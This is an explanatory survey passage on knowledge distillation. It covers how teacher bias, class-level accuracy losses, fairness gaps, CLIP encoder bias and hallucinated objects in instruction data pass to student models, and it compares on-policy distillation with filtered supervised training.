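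Training a student on residuals can reduce the effect of a teacher's bias. Suppose the teacher's output is always 20% too small, whatever it is trained to predict. If the right answer is 10, a student that copies the teacher learns 8, and more data won't help. If the teacher instead estimates the residual, which is the student's output minus the right answer, a student that starts at 0 has a residual of −10. The teacher estimates it as −8, and the student moves to 8. The next residual is −2, which the teacher estimates as −1.6, so the student moves to 9.6, and then to 9.92. The bias applies only to the remaining error, which shrinks to a fifth of its size in each round.

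This doesn't work for something the teacher can't represent at all. If the teacher's estimate of some part of the residual is always zero, as it would be for the missing factor in Hara and Hino's model, the student never gets that correction. The main theorem in *Residual-as-Teacher* reflects this. For convex learning problems, it bounds how much worse the student can be than the best student of its kind, and the bound depends on how accurately the teacher estimates the student's error at the end of training.

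Yamamoto and Wainwright also prove that using residuals can have a large advantage over copying. Their example uses kernel ridge regression, a method that fits smooth curves and is biased towards flatter ones. If the student copies the teacher's outputs, its error stays above a fixed level, however much source data the teacher gets and however the developer tunes the student. With residuals, the error falls towards zero at the fastest rate any method could achieve, apart from a constant factor. In one version of the problem, the squared error is proportional to n^(−2/3), where n is the number of labelled examples, so eight times as many examples reduce it to a quarter. The theorem doesn't establish that copying fails this badly with every teacher.

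The image experiment used ImageNette, a set of about 13,400 photographs in ten easy classes. The source images were clean, and the target images had distortions such as pixelation at five levels of severity. The teachers were deliberately limited networks, and the most biased had only four units in its first layer. With mild distortion, copying gave slightly better results. As the distortion increased, the residual method overtook copying, and with one kind of blur its advantage was much larger for the more biased teacher. Copying is simpler and does well when the teacher is accurate on the target data, so the residual method is worth the extra work mainly when the teacher is inaccurate on that data.

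Developers must retrain the teacher in every round, which is considerable extra work. They can't do this with a model they can only query over the internet, and it would be expensive with a very large one. In the ImageNette test, the teacher and student were both small models whose input was 40 numbers that a pretrained network extracted from each photograph. A company could do something similar with a large model's features. *Iterative Calibration and Learning* (2026) deals with teacher bias in language-model distillation.

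The source labels must also be independent of the teacher. Suppose the hospital used Teacher B's labels as the truth. A student that called every female doctor a nurse would then have a residual of zero on the 60% that Teacher B mislabelled, and the method would push the student towards Teacher B's answers. With correct labels, the residuals for female doctors are large, and the teacher can learn to predict them if its features distinguish female doctors from female nurses.

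## Which classes and groups lose when image classifiers are distilled

Distillation can raise a student's average accuracy while lowering its accuracy on the classes it finds hardest. *Teacher's pet* (Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2021) was the first systematic study of this effect. It compared two ResNet-34 students on ImageNet, one distilled from a teacher of the same design (self-distillation) and the other trained only on the true labels. The distilled student's average accuracy was 0.4 percentage points higher, but its accuracy on its ten worst classes was 2.6 points lower.

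They then tried other sizes. The number in each model's name is its number of layers, and the changes are in percentage points relative to a control student of the same size.

| Teacher | Student | All classes | Ten worst classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | +0.39 | −0.43 |
| ResNet-50 | ResNet-34 | +0.39 | −2.05 |
| ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 | −0.09 | −1.00 |
| ResNet-34 | ResNet-34 | +0.42 | −2.60 |
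| ResNet-34 | ResNet-18 | +0.15 | −3.60 |
| ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | −0.13 | −3.80 |

The worst classes lost accuracy every time. When teacher and student were the same size, smaller models lost more. But each figure depends on few photographs. ImageNet's usual test set has 50 per class, or 500 for ten classes, so 2.6 points is 13 photographs. Some rows also share a control student, so the six results aren't fully independent.

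### Confident mistakes

To find the cause, Lukasik and colleagues made an uneven version of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. In their version, the most common class had 100 times as many training pictures as the rarest. Self-distillation raised average accuracy on it from 43.2% to 45.4% but lowered accuracy on the ten worst classes from 2.3% to 0.9%.

For each test picture they computed the teacher's margin:

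margin = probability of the true class − highest probability of any wrong class

The margin is negative when the teacher is wrong, and close to −1 when the teacher is also highly confident. When the classes were sorted by the teacher's accuracy into ten sets of ten, the average margin was negative in five sets. In those five, the student generally amplified the teacher's errors and was even less accurate than the teacher.

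These errors reached the student differently from the hospital's wrong labels in the previous section. A large network usually classifies nearly all its own training pictures correctly, so the teacher gave the student few wrong answers during training. Lukasik and colleagues argue that a student that copies the teacher's probabilities on training pictures also comes to resemble it on new ones, including where the teacher fails. They found the same pattern in ImageNet's hardest classes, even though the teacher's probabilities had only 20% of the weight in the loss, so the true label always counted for more.

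Distillation did no harm on some datasets. On ordinary CIFAR-100, it raised average accuracy by 1.9 points and accuracy on the worst class by 3.3. It also helped the worst class by 4.4 points on a version of CIFAR-10 with uneven class sizes, so rarity alone doesn't predict a loss. The effect seems to depend on whether a model of that kind can learn the class at all. Distillation helped the worst classes on the three datasets where the control student got at least 45% of its worst class right, and hurt them on the three where that figure was 14% or less.

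In a separate series on the uneven CIFAR-100, Lukasik and colleagues repeated distillation, using each student as the next teacher. Accuracy on the ten worst classes fell from 3.0% in the control student to 0.9% after one round and zero after two. Average accuracy was still slightly above the control student's after three rounds, so a developer who checked only the average would have missed the decline. This is a concern for anyone who labels data with a model that was itself a student, such as OWLv2.

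### Trusting the teacher less on some classes

The remedy that Lukasik and colleagues propose is to give the teacher a separate weight for each class. They measure the teacher on held-out pictures with true labels and set the weight for class y to

α_y = max(0, average of [p_y − mean probability of the other classes])

where p_y is the probability the teacher gives the true class. Suppose the robot company's teacher gives "pedestrian" an average probability of 0.8 on photographs of pedestrians. The other two classes, cyclist and traffic cone, then average 0.1 each, and the teacher's weight for pedestrians is 0.7. If it gives "cyclist" only 0.3 on photographs of cyclists, the others average 0.35, the difference is negative, and the student learns cyclists from the true labels alone. With hundreds of classes the second term almost vanishes, so the weight is roughly the teacher's average probability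 for the right answer.

The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Classes | Control student | Ordinary distillation | Separate weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | All | 73.3 | 75.2 | 75.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ten worst | 52.1 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Uneven CIFAR-100 | All | 43.2 | 45.4 | 48.6 |
| Uneven CIFAR-100 | Ten worst | 2.3 | 0.9 | 4.2 |
| ImageNet | All | 76.4 | 76.4 | 76.6 |
| ImageNet | Ten worst | 23.6 | 22.0 | 23.2 |

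On ImageNet the weights recovered most of the loss, but on an uneven version of ImageNet they did not help the 100 worst classes. The choice of weights seems to matter, since shuffling them among the classes of CIFAR-100 lowered accuracy on the ten worst by about 3.5 points.

The clusters that Kang and colleagues describe may explain why weighting by class can work. If one cluster of the teacher's predictions contains pictures from several true classes, mixing in true labels can split it into a separate cluster for each class. A weight for cyclists then changes how far the pictures of cyclists move without affecting the pictures of pedestrians that started in the same cluster. The method requires true labels, both to set the weights and to replace the teacher's predictions where its weight is low.

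### Temperature and the teacher's profile

Mohammadshahi and Ioannou counted how many classes distillation affects in total, which losses in the ten worst classes don't show. For each setting, they trained five teachers, five control students and five distilled students from different random starts. They divided each class's accuracy by the model's overall accuracy so that a uniform rise or fall would not register. They then used Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal spread, to check whether this ratio had changed. They counted a class as affected if a difference that large would arise by chance less than about 5% of the time.

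These are their results on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 teacher and a ResNet-18 student. The control students averaged 68.6% accuracy and the teachers 76.1%.

| Temperature | Distilled student's accuracy | Classes that differ from control student | Classes that differ from teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68.9% | 77 | 314 |
| 5 | 69.9% | 190 | 218 |
| 10 | 70.8% | 408 | 86 |
| 20 | 70.2% | 427 | 77 |
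| 40 | 69.0% | 223 | 238 |

The paper's main figure, that distillation affects up to 41% of classes, comes from the 408 classes flagged at temperature 10. A 5% threshold applied to 1,000 classes would flag about 50 by chance even if distillation changed none, and Mohammadshahi and Ioannou mention no correction for this. The 77 classes flagged at temperature 2 are not much more than chance would give, though the 408 clearly are. The test also counts both gains and losses, and overall accuracy rose.

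Read together, the two right-hand columns show that as the temperature rises to 10 or 20, the student's pattern of strong and weak classes moves away from the control student's and towards the teacher's. This is good evidence that the student inherits the pattern from the teacher. It also shows that a higher temperature makes the student a closer copy within this range, which the arithmetic of the loss could not settle. At 40 the trend reverses, because the teacher's probabilities are then nearly uniform and carry little information.

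### Group gaps on CelebA

Mohammadshahi and Ioannou also measured gaps, in percentage points, between groups of people. They trained models to recognise whether a person is smiling, using CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities. They compared people labelled "young" in the dataset with everyone else, who made up 22% of the training photographs.

| Model | Equalized odds difference | Demographic parity difference |
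|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 4.69 | 9.41 |
| Control student | 6.11 | 10.60 |
| Distilled, temperature 1 | 6.02 | 9.97 |
| Distilled, temperature 4 | 5.36 | 9.38 |
| Distilled, temperature 10 | 4.98 | 8.86 |
| Distilled, temperature 20 | 5.12 | 9.28 |
| Distilled, temperature 40 | 6.05 | 10.12 |

At temperature 10, the student closed about 80% of the gap in equalized odds between the control student and the teacher, and it did better than the teacher on demographic parity. Both improvements had mostly disappeared by temperature 40. The results were similar for recognising eyeglasses.

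Equalized odds is the safer measure here because the groups' true rates differ. In the training set, 51% of the young people were smiling, compared with 47% of the others. On CelebA, no student had a smaller equalized-odds gap than its teacher. One student did on a set of social-media posts, where the task was to recognise toxic language and the groups were posts that mention gender and posts that don't. That student, distilled at temperature 9, had a gap of 1.28 points, compared with 1.63 for the teacher and 4.79 for the control student.

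Mohammadshahi and Ioannou suggest that the teacher's knowledge makes the student attend more to demographic attributes. A simpler explanation for most of the result is that the teacher was fairer than the control student, so a student that copied the teacher more closely became fairer too. That doesn't explain how a student can become fairer than its teacher.

### Why both findings can be right

Lukasik and colleagues found harm where Mohammadshahi and Ioannou found mostly benefit, but the two studies used different kinds of teacher. In self-distillation, the teacher has the same design and training data as the control student, so the distilled student inherits the teacher's mistakes but gains little skill. The CelebA teacher was larger, more accurate and fairer than its student.

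The subgroups also differed. The models mostly get ImageNet's ten hardest classes wrong. On CelebA, every model had an accuracy of at least about 92%, and even the smaller age group had about 35,000 training photographs. Few teachers would be confidently wrong about most of a group like that.

The measures also differ. Lukasik and colleagues report accuracy, while a fairness gap is the difference between two rates and can shrink when both get worse. If a student's recall falls from 95% to 92% for one group and from 89% to 88% for another, the gap narrows from 6 points to 4. The count of 408 affected classes doesn't distinguish gains from losses, so some of those classes could have lost as much as Lukasik and colleagues' worst ten.

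The training settings also differed widely. On ImageNet, Lukasik and colleagues gave the teacher a weight of 0.2 at temperature 0.9, while Mohammadshahi and Ioannou used a weight of 0.8 and temperatures of 2 or more. Nobody has run both sets of measurements on the same students, which would show how much each difference matters. It is also hard to explain simply why a ResNet-34 student lost 2 points on its ten worst classes even when its teacher was the larger ResNet-50, from which it should have been able to learn something extra.

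### Four teachers, one kind of student

If students inherit bias from their teachers, changing only how biased the teacher is should change how biased the student is. Jung, Yu and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, using altered CIFAR-10 pictures. They merged the ten classes into two, then added grainy noise to some pictures and changed the contrast of others. The noise stood for membership of a group, such as being a woman. It tended to occur with one of the two classes, so a classifier could use it as a shortcut. The contrast change stood for a trait that often accompanies membership but doesn't define it, such as long hair.

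A model's dependence on contrast is the percentage of pictures for which its answer changes when the contrast change is added or removed. The student's group gap is the equalized odds difference between pictures with and without grain, in percentage points.

| Teacher's training | Teacher's dependence | Student's dependence | Student's group gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to ignore grain | 41.5 | 18.1 | 12.7 |
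| Ordinary | 21.4 | 11.7 | 7.3 |
| Distilled from the ordinary teacher | 11.7 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| Ordinary, on data where grain and contrast were unrelated | 10.8 | 4.7 | 4.0 |

The less a teacher depended on contrast, the smaller its student's gap. This is the order we would expect if students inherit that dependence from their teachers, but there were only four teachers, and the groups were patterns of noise.

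The size of the gaps doesn't apply to ordinary distillation, because Jung and colleagues trained their student differently. It learns to match the average of the teacher's features for two versions of each picture, one with grain and one without, instead of copying the features for each picture. Much of the grain's influence therefore cancels out, which probably explains why even the student of the worst teacher had a gap of only 12.7 points, compared with 27.5 for a classifier trained without a teacher.

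The worst teacher had passed a fairness test. When the researchers added or removed grain, its answer changed for only about 2% of pictures, against 18% for the ordinary teacher. It had stopped using the grain and relied on contrast instead. Jung and colleagues found the same problem with faces. They trained classifiers to recognise blond hair on CelebA and used an image editor to change the apparent sex of the people in the photographs. A model that they trained to give the same answer before and after the edit became more sensitive to hair length, and its gap between men and women rose from 47 to 51 points. A developer who chose the teacher whose answers changed least after the edit would therefore have chosen the one with the larger gap. A student of the ordinary model, trained with the averaging method, had a gap of 13 points but lost about 2.5 points of accuracy.

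### Does debiasing reach the student?

Much of a teacher's debiasing is lost when it is distilled into a smaller student. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* tested eight debiasing methods, along with ordinary training, on models of five sizes. The two image tasks were recognising blond hair on CelebA, where hair colour correlates with gender, and telling water birds from land birds against misleading backgrounds. The main measure for images was the gap between accuracy on ordinary test data and on the group with the lowest accuracy.

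The researchers compared each distilled student with its teacher and with a control student of the same size, trained with the debiasing method but without a teacher. The control students were usually at least as accurate as the distilled students on the worst-off group. On the image tasks with the second-largest teacher, the control student was 7.5 points more accurate for that group at the smallest size and 2.3 points more accurate at the teacher's own size. With the largest teacher, the difference ranged from 4.3 points in the control student's favour to 0.5 points in the distilled student's. Distillation did improve accuracy on ordinary test data, which most developers would check first.

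A larger teacher did not always produce a less biased student. For the smallest students under ordinary training, moving from a medium teacher to the next size up widened the gap from 6.5 to 8.1 points. The researchers suggest that a small student can't imitate a teacher so much larger than itself.

The differences between methods are clearest in the text experiments. Two methods train a second, deliberately biased model and use it to correct the main one, and their students changed in similar ways. A third method, kernel whitening, tries to separate the misleading cue from the useful information in the model's features, and its results followed a different pattern. Results for kernel whitening and one of the first two methods also varied a lot with model size and the random start. A developer therefore can't expect a debiasing result from one teacher to hold for every student.

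Averaged over text and images, the teacher's gap and the student's differed by 12.7 points under ordinary distillation. Training both models on better data, which for images meant balanced groups, reduced the difference to 8.2 points. Distilling in steps through models of intermediate size reduced it to 9.9, and starting the student from the teacher's weights reduced it to 11.5.

The gain from distilling in steps does not necessarily contradict Lukasik and colleagues' finding that repeated distillation wiped out accuracy on the worst classes. Their students all stayed the same size, so each round added errors without making the next step easier. When a company has to shrink a model a great deal, an intermediate step may be worthwhile, provided someone measures accuracy on the worst-off groups after each step.

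### One student, two directions

Distillation can narrow the gap between groups for one attribute and widen it for another in the same student. *Distilling Foundation Models for Agentic What-If Reasoning* (Dey and Kumar, 2026) distilled TabPFN, a foundation model for tabular data that takes labelled rows as context and predicts new ones without further training. The models predicted from US census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, as a stand-in for loan approval. The student had 8,546 parameters, about 6,200 times fewer than the teacher, and was 84.5% accurate, compared with 85.0% for the teacher.

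| Attribute | Measure | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Equalized odds difference | 0.093 | 0.080 |
| Sex | Demographic parity difference | 0.180 | 0.176 |
| Race | Equalized odds difference | 0.431 | 0.490 |
| Race | Demographic parity difference | 0.240 | 0.256 |

The student identified more of the high earners in the racial groups, but the gap between the highest and lowest true positive rates widened because the groups' rates rose by different amounts. For Black applicants, the rate rose from 0.474 to 0.632.

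These rates are based on very few people. The test set had 2,000 people, and Dey and Kumar included any racial group with at least 20. The two rates for Black applicants are exactly what 9 and 12 out of 19 people would give, so the improvement may reflect only three applicants. In a group with only five high earners, one person changes the true positive rate by 20 points, far more than the 6-point widening. Dey and Kumar also trained only one student for this comparison. It shows that the two gaps can move in opposite directions in one student, but it is weak evidence that distillation tends to widen gaps by race.

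Lukasik and colleagues had used the same census data for a similar test, with a forest of 500 decision trees as the teacher and a single tree as the student. Overall accuracy, with both income classes counted equally, rose from 76.2% to 79.3%. Accuracy fell by 5.9 points for Asian and Pacific Islander men with low incomes and rose by 19.6 points for those with high incomes. Both changes would fit a student that was simply predicting a high income more often, which would produce fewer missed high earners and more false alarms. Whether such a group has gained depends on which mistake does more harm. In lending, a missed high earner loses credit they could have repaid, while a false alarm may leave a low earner with a debt they can't afford.

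Dey and Kumar's student model kept 99.5% of its teacher's accuracy, but that figure does not reflect any of these changes. In *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, Wang (2026) argues that researchers too often treat a retained score as proof that the student kept its teacher's abilities. Wang proposes that anyone who publishes a distilled model should state what it lost and why the loss is acceptable for the intended use.

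### From ordinary classifiers to foundation models

None of the teachers in these studies was a vision-language model. TabPFN, which works on tables, is the only one that developers would normally call a foundation model and use without further training. Most of the others were ordinary classifiers that researchers trained on the task's own labels. The teachers in *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* had general pretraining before researchers trained them on each task.

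The harm to badly modelled classes probably carries over to fully automated pipelines, and may be greater there. Lukasik and colleagues' ImageNet student also had the true label for every training photograph. In a fully automated pipeline, the teacher mislabels some of the photographs that the student learns from, and the student has no true labels to correct those mistakes. Griffin and colleagues' results on riders suggest how much larger the loss can then be.

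The benefit of a high temperature is less certain with a vision-language teacher. In all of Mohammadshahi and Ioannou's group tests, the teacher was fairer than the control student, so a student that copied it more closely would be fairer too. But a vision-language teacher may well be less fair than a small model trained on good human labels, as CLIP's harmful labels for people with darker skin suggest. A high temperature would then presumably bring the student closer to the teacher's larger gap between groups. Developers should therefore compare the teacher with a control student, group by group, before raising the temperature to make a model fairer.

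## Small vision-language models built from larger ones

A small vision-language model writes sentences about an image, and developers usually build one from parts of larger models. A common design joins an image encoder, often CLIP's, to a language model through a connector, a small network that converts the encoder's embeddings into a form the language model can use. Developers then train this combined model on questions about images, with answers written by a larger model. The larger models' errors can reach the small model through the reused encoder or the written answers. Researchers have clear evidence that invented details pass through the answers. The evidence on reused encoders is mixed, and whether their errors carry over seems to depend on how much of the model developers retrain and on what data they use.

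### Biases in a reused encoder

Experiments with ordinary image classifiers found that a bias can survive retraining on data that don't contain it. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, explain why with a simple classifier whose score is a weighted sum of an image's features, w · x. Each training step changes the weights by a multiple of

(σ(w · x) − y) · x

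where y is the true label, 0 or 1, and σ turns the score into a probability. Suppose one feature is 1 when the picture contains a yellow square and 0 otherwise, and the original model learned a weight of 2 for it. If no picture in the new dataset contains a yellow square, that part of every update is zero and the weight stays at 2. The bias has no effect until someone shows the finished model a yellow square.

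Salman and colleagues added yellow squares to some of ImageNet's dog pictures, trained a network on the altered dataset, and adapted it to other tasks. Squares in the test pictures then caused more mistakes than they did in networks originally trained without squares. The effect was strongest when the researchers retrained only the last layer. Adding squares at random to the new training pictures, so that a square no longer predicted any class, removed the bias when they retrained every layer, but only part of it when they retrained just the last one. In a similar test with faces, a network first trained on mostly old men and young women still linked men with old age after the researchers retrained only its last layer on balanced data.

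Bias from earlier training can also fade as the amount of new data grows. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, trained one network to classify gender and three control networks to recognise other attributes, such as hats. They then retrained every layer on 1,024 celebrity photographs for each of 11 new attributes and compared the false positive rates for women and men. For four attributes, the network first trained on gender had a larger gap than any of the controls. This difference faded at about 512 photographs for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes. The difference was larger for attributes that occur mostly with one gender and for those that are harder to see than gender.

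Small changes to the new data corrected much of the problem. In one test, women made up 20% of the people with bags under their eyes, and the false positive gap was 46 points. When Wang and Russakovsky raised women's share to 30%, the gap fell to 27 points with no loss of accuracy. At 40%, the gap fell to 5 points, and accuracy dropped slightly.

### Ten students from ten CLIP models

Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *From Global to Local*, looked for the same kind of transfer in vision-language models built on CLIP and found no consistent pattern. They began by measuring social bias in 29 CLIP models that differed in size and training data. One measure was the gap between groups in how often a model finds the right caption for a picture. The other, MaxSkew, takes a description such as "a smart person", finds the 1,000 face photographs that match it best, and computes

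MaxSkew = the largest value, over all groups, of ln(share of the 1,000 / share of all the faces)

If men are half of all the faces but 70% of the 1,000, MaxSkew is ln(0.7/0.5), or 0.34. With no skew it is 0.

They chose ten of these models that were about equally accurate but differed in bias, and built a student from each. They froze the CLIP encoder and the language model and trained only the connector, using the same data for every student. They measured bias in the students' answers and captions. For several attributes, they paired each measure taken before adaptation with measures taken after it, which gave 28 comparisons. For each comparison they computed Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the CLIP models and their students have the same order of bias and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

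Most of the correlations were weak, and none reached the usual 0.05 significance threshold, although about one in 28 would be expected to by chance. The strongest, between ethnicity bias in CLIP and skin-tone bias in the students, was 0.61 (p = 0.06). The direction of a gap didn't reliably carry over either. A CLIP model that did better on people with lighter skin could produce a student that did better on people with darker skin.

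This is weaker evidence against transfer than it may seem. With only ten models, a correlation has to be about 0.65 to reach the threshold, so a true correlation of 0.5 would be missed about two times in three. A correlation also can't reveal a bias that all the models share equally. If all ten CLIP models linked women with housework to the same degree and passed that link on in full, there would be no differences to correlate. Still, the result suggests that developers probably can't rely on getting a fairer student by picking the CLIP model with the lowest bias score.

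Ramos and colleagues think the pattern is inconsistent because adaptation makes the encoders' outputs more alike. The language model is frozen, so every connector has to translate its encoder's output into the same space. To test this, they computed each model's similarity scores for every pair of images in a dataset, then compared the scores across models. The average agreement between models rose from 0.940 before adaptation to 0.994 after it, and the spread fell to less than a fifth of its earlier value.

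That fits their explanation, but the measure would also rise if the connectors simply mapped all the images close together. Suppose one model gives three pairs of images similarities of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.92, and another gives them 0.93, 0.91 and 0.95. The models disagree about which pair is most alike, yet the cosine similarity between their lists is 0.999. Students that do converge can also converge on a shared bias, such as one from the language model or the training answers.

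The explanation applies only to encoders adapted to a frozen language model. If developers also train the language model, the connectors no longer have a fixed target to match. When developers use CLIP's embeddings unchanged, as in zero-shot classification, they adapt nothing, and Ramos and colleagues cite earlier evidence that CLIP's biases do carry over in such cases.

Their results don't necessarily conflict with the earlier ones. Salman and colleagues also froze the encoder, but they planted a strong bias and compared the result with a clean control, which is a far more sensitive test than ranking ten models with natural differences. The CLIP students' connectors also learned from more than 558,000 examples. In Wang and Russakovsky's experiments, the effect faded at a few thousand, although they retrained every layer.

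A CLIP model's bias ranking also depends on the test images. Ramos and colleagues sorted their images into groups that all 29 models placed together, such as sports scenes and people with guitars. The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias on the full dataset had the highest on the guitar pictures. Across the models, gender bias on the full dataset correlated at 0.59 with bias on watermarked photographs, but at −0.01 with bias on sports scenes. Some groups may have had little more than 100 images, so chance probably explains part of the change in rankings. Even so, a robot company should measure an encoder's bias on pavement scenes before it relies on a published ranking.

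A teacher's rank is also a poor guide to how capable its student will be. Developers sometimes distil a large encoder into a smaller one before using it in a vision-language model. In *When Better Teachers Don't Make Better Students*, Tuchinda, Pengpun and colleagues (2025) distilled five encoders into students with about 5.5 million parameters each, then combined each student with the same small language model to make a vision-language model. The averages below cover a range of visual question-answering tests.

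| Teacher | Parameters | Average with teacher's encoder | Average with student's encoder | Student's ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 428 million | 38.8 | 30.4 | 25.3% |
| CLIP, large | 304 million | 36.9 | 30.3 | 34.6% |
| DFN, large | 304 million | 35.5 | 31.3 | 37.6% |
| CLIP, base | 86 million | 34.7 | 31.0 | 36.6% |
| DFN, base | 86 million | 33.8 | 30.5 | 39.7% |

Of the five students, the one trained from the best teacher had the lowest ImageNet accuracy, and the one trained from the worst teacher had the highest. On question answering, all five scored within about one point of each other. Tuchinda and colleagues didn't measure social bias, so we can't tell from their results whether the students kept their teachers' biases while losing so much of the teachers' skill.

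### Objects that were never in the picture

The second route is instruction data, meaning questions or requests about images paired with answers for the student to imitate. In 2023, developers often produced this data with a text-only version of GPT-4. They gave it human-written captions for a photograph and the positions of the objects, and it wrote the answers without access to the photograph. It filled the gaps with things such scenes usually contain. *HalluciDoctor* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2023) examined a widely used dataset of this kind, LLaVA's 158,000 examples, and found that 28.1% of the sentences mentioned an object that was not in the image. One description added "a few traffic lights" and said people were flying kites when they were sitting and watching.

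Inventions like these are systematic, because they follow from the type of scene. Suppose the robot company's teacher mentions traffic lights in its descriptions of 600 out of 1,000 street photographs, but only 300 of the photographs contain any. If a small student can't make out distant traffic lights, the photographs may all look alike to it. If it then always writes the more likely version, the majority rule applies, and it will mention traffic lights in all 1,000 descriptions. It will be wrong about 700 photographs, compared with the teacher's 300.

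Yu and colleagues tested how much of students' invention comes from the data by cleaning the dataset and retraining on it. Their program worked in four steps:

1. It split each answer into separate claims about objects, their properties and the relations between them.
2. ChatGPT turned each claim into a question.
3. Three vision-language models answered the question from the image, and the program scored how well their answers agreed with the claim.
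4. If the average score was below 0.5, ChatGPT removed the claim and smoothed over the sentence.

They then trained two models, MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl, on each version of the data and had them describe 500 new photographs. The table shows the percentage of sentences that mention an object that isn't in the photograph.

| | Original data | Cleaned data | Cleaned data plus altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
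| Training answers | 28.1 | 8.3 | – |
| MiniGPT-4's descriptions | 35.0 | 19.6 | 16.6 |
| mPLUG-Owl's descriptions | 32.6 | 22.2 | 19.3 |

Each model started from the same point in every run, so the difference comes from the data. Cleaning removed about 70% of the invented objects from the training answers but cut those in the students' descriptions by only 44% and 32%. Some of the remaining errors probably come from the models' earlier training. The exact figures are uncertain because the detector Grounding DINO helped determine which objects were in the training images, and MiniGPT-4 was also one of the three checkers.

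The last column adds pictures meant to break the habit of inferring one object from another, such as a car from a road. The researchers pasted the object into scenes where it seldom appears. Their formula for choosing a scene multiplies two factors, and for most scenes it reduces to

score = (how often the scene's object appears with roads) / (how often it appears with cars)

Suppose benches appear with roads 200 times and with cars 20 times. Their score is 200/20, or 10. If buses appear with roads 800 times and with cars 700 times, their score is only about 1.1. The program would therefore add cars to pictures of benches, where a car is plausible but rarely appears.

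*Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (2025) found the same behavior in a newer model, LLaVA-1.5. The paper masked objects in photographs with black boxes and tested the model on the results. It reports that LLaVA-1.5 did worse on photographs from its own training set than on new ones, perhaps because it had learned what the training photographs were supposed to contain.

Teachers that can see the image make fewer mistakes but still make some. In *HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2026), people checked about 104,000 sentences from captions by a range of models. They found errors in 26.6% of sentences by ShareGPT, an older captioning model, and in 6.5% of those by GPT-5. If errors were independent, about a third of six-sentence descriptions by GPT-5 would contain at least one. *Low-hallucination Synthetic Captions for Large-Scale Vision-Language Model Pre-training* (2025)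 uses a stricter count, treating a caption as free of hallucination only if every detail is right.

The errors that remain are harder to catch. Saito and colleagues asked models to score each sentence for accuracy and measured how often a correct sentence scored higher than a wrong one, where guessing would give 50%. Gemini 3 Pro reached 85% on ShareGPT's captions but only 54% on its own captions. Llama 4 rated the wrong sentences as more probable text than the correct ones, even when they were paired with an unrelated image. A student model can easily learn a false detail that fits the usual patterns of language. Filtering still reduced the error rate in GPT-4o's captions, which fell to 5.0% when Saito and colleagues kept only the 20% of sentences that Llama 4 scored highest.

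Social bias in captions can reach students in the same way, as Hirota and colleagues' retraining experiments showed.

### Training on the student's own attempts

A student that learns only from the teacher's finished answers is not trained to recover from its own mistakes. Each next word follows the teacher's text during training but the student's own text in use, where one mistake can lead to another. *MMVistaReason* (2026) describes on-policy distillation as a remedy for this mismatch. The student writes an answer, and the teacher gives its own probabilities for each next token (a word or part of a word), based on the student's text so far. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

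Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Do As I Do, Not As I Say*, compared this method with supervised training on filtered answers. Their teacher had 8 billion parameters and their student 2 billion, and they froze the student's image encoder so that only its language side changed. In the supervised version, the teacher solved each problem once, the researchers kept the solutions whose final answer was correct, and the student learned to reproduce them. In the on-policy version, the loss at each token was

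D = Σ s(v) · ln( s(v) / t(v) )

where s(v) and t(v) are the student's and the teacher's probabilities for a possible next token v. Suppose the only options are to stop or to continue. If the student gives stopping a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.9, the loss is 1.36. If both give it 0.0001, the loss is zero, however long the answer has already run. The loss measures agreement with the teacher, which is no help when the teacher wouldn't stop either.

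On ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, the teacher finished 99% of its solutions and the problem did not appear. With 300 training questions, the on-policy students got 82.6% right and the supervised students got 79.9%. Most of that lead disappeared when Yang and colleagues chose a better length for the supervised training. With all 3,000 questions, the supervised students were slightly ahead, at 84.0% to 82.5%.

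On Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems, the teacher hit the 1,536-token limit before finishing 22% of its solutions. The results below are percentages averaged over four students.

| Training problems | Correct, supervised | Correct, on-policy | Finished, supervised | Finished, on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 42.3 | 40.4 | 78 | 64 |
| 300 | 42.0 | 41.9 | 73 | 62 |
| 900 | 48.1 | 40.2 | 76 | 63 |
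| 2,101 | 47.8 | 41.1 | 76 | 64 |

With 900 problems, the on-policy students scored 7.9 points lower than the supervised students, and 6.6 of those points came from problems that only one of the two methods finished. Raising the answer limit to 4,096 tokens cut the supervised students' unfinished answers from 120 to 50 out of 500, but the on-policy students' fell only from 186 to 168.

The student had finished 65% of the problems before any training, so the on-policy students mostly kept a weakness they already had. A second experiment gives better evidence that the method does harm. Yang and colleagues gave on-policy training to the supervised students, which had finished 76% of the test problems. Afterwards they finished 62%, so the training had undone their earlier improvement.

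### What filtering stops and what it lets through

To find out which part of the filter mattered, Yang and colleagues trained supervised students on three versions of the teacher's solutions, again with 900 problems.

| Solutions the student learned from | Finished | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Only those with a correct answer | 76% | 48.1% |
| All finished ones, right or wrong | 74% | 47.3% |
| All of them | 69% | 44.5% |

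Keeping every finished solution worked almost as well as keeping only the correct ones, although about 29% of the finished solutions in the full dataset had a wrong answer. The filter seems to help mostly by removing solutions that never end. The comparison can't rule out a benefit of up to about three points from correctness, and the larger size of the finished set may have made up for some of its errors.

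A filter for finished answers lets wrong ones through, and even a filter for correct answers keeps solutions that reach the right number by faulty reasoning or after misreading the figure. The correctness filter also removed 45% of the geometry solutions, so the student was trained on no worked examples for the problems the teacher couldn't solve. This filter also needs a known answer to check against. A description of a street has none, so an invented traffic light passes unless someone compares the text with the picture. Neither filter would catch traits that pass through data that contain no mention of them, which the next section covers.

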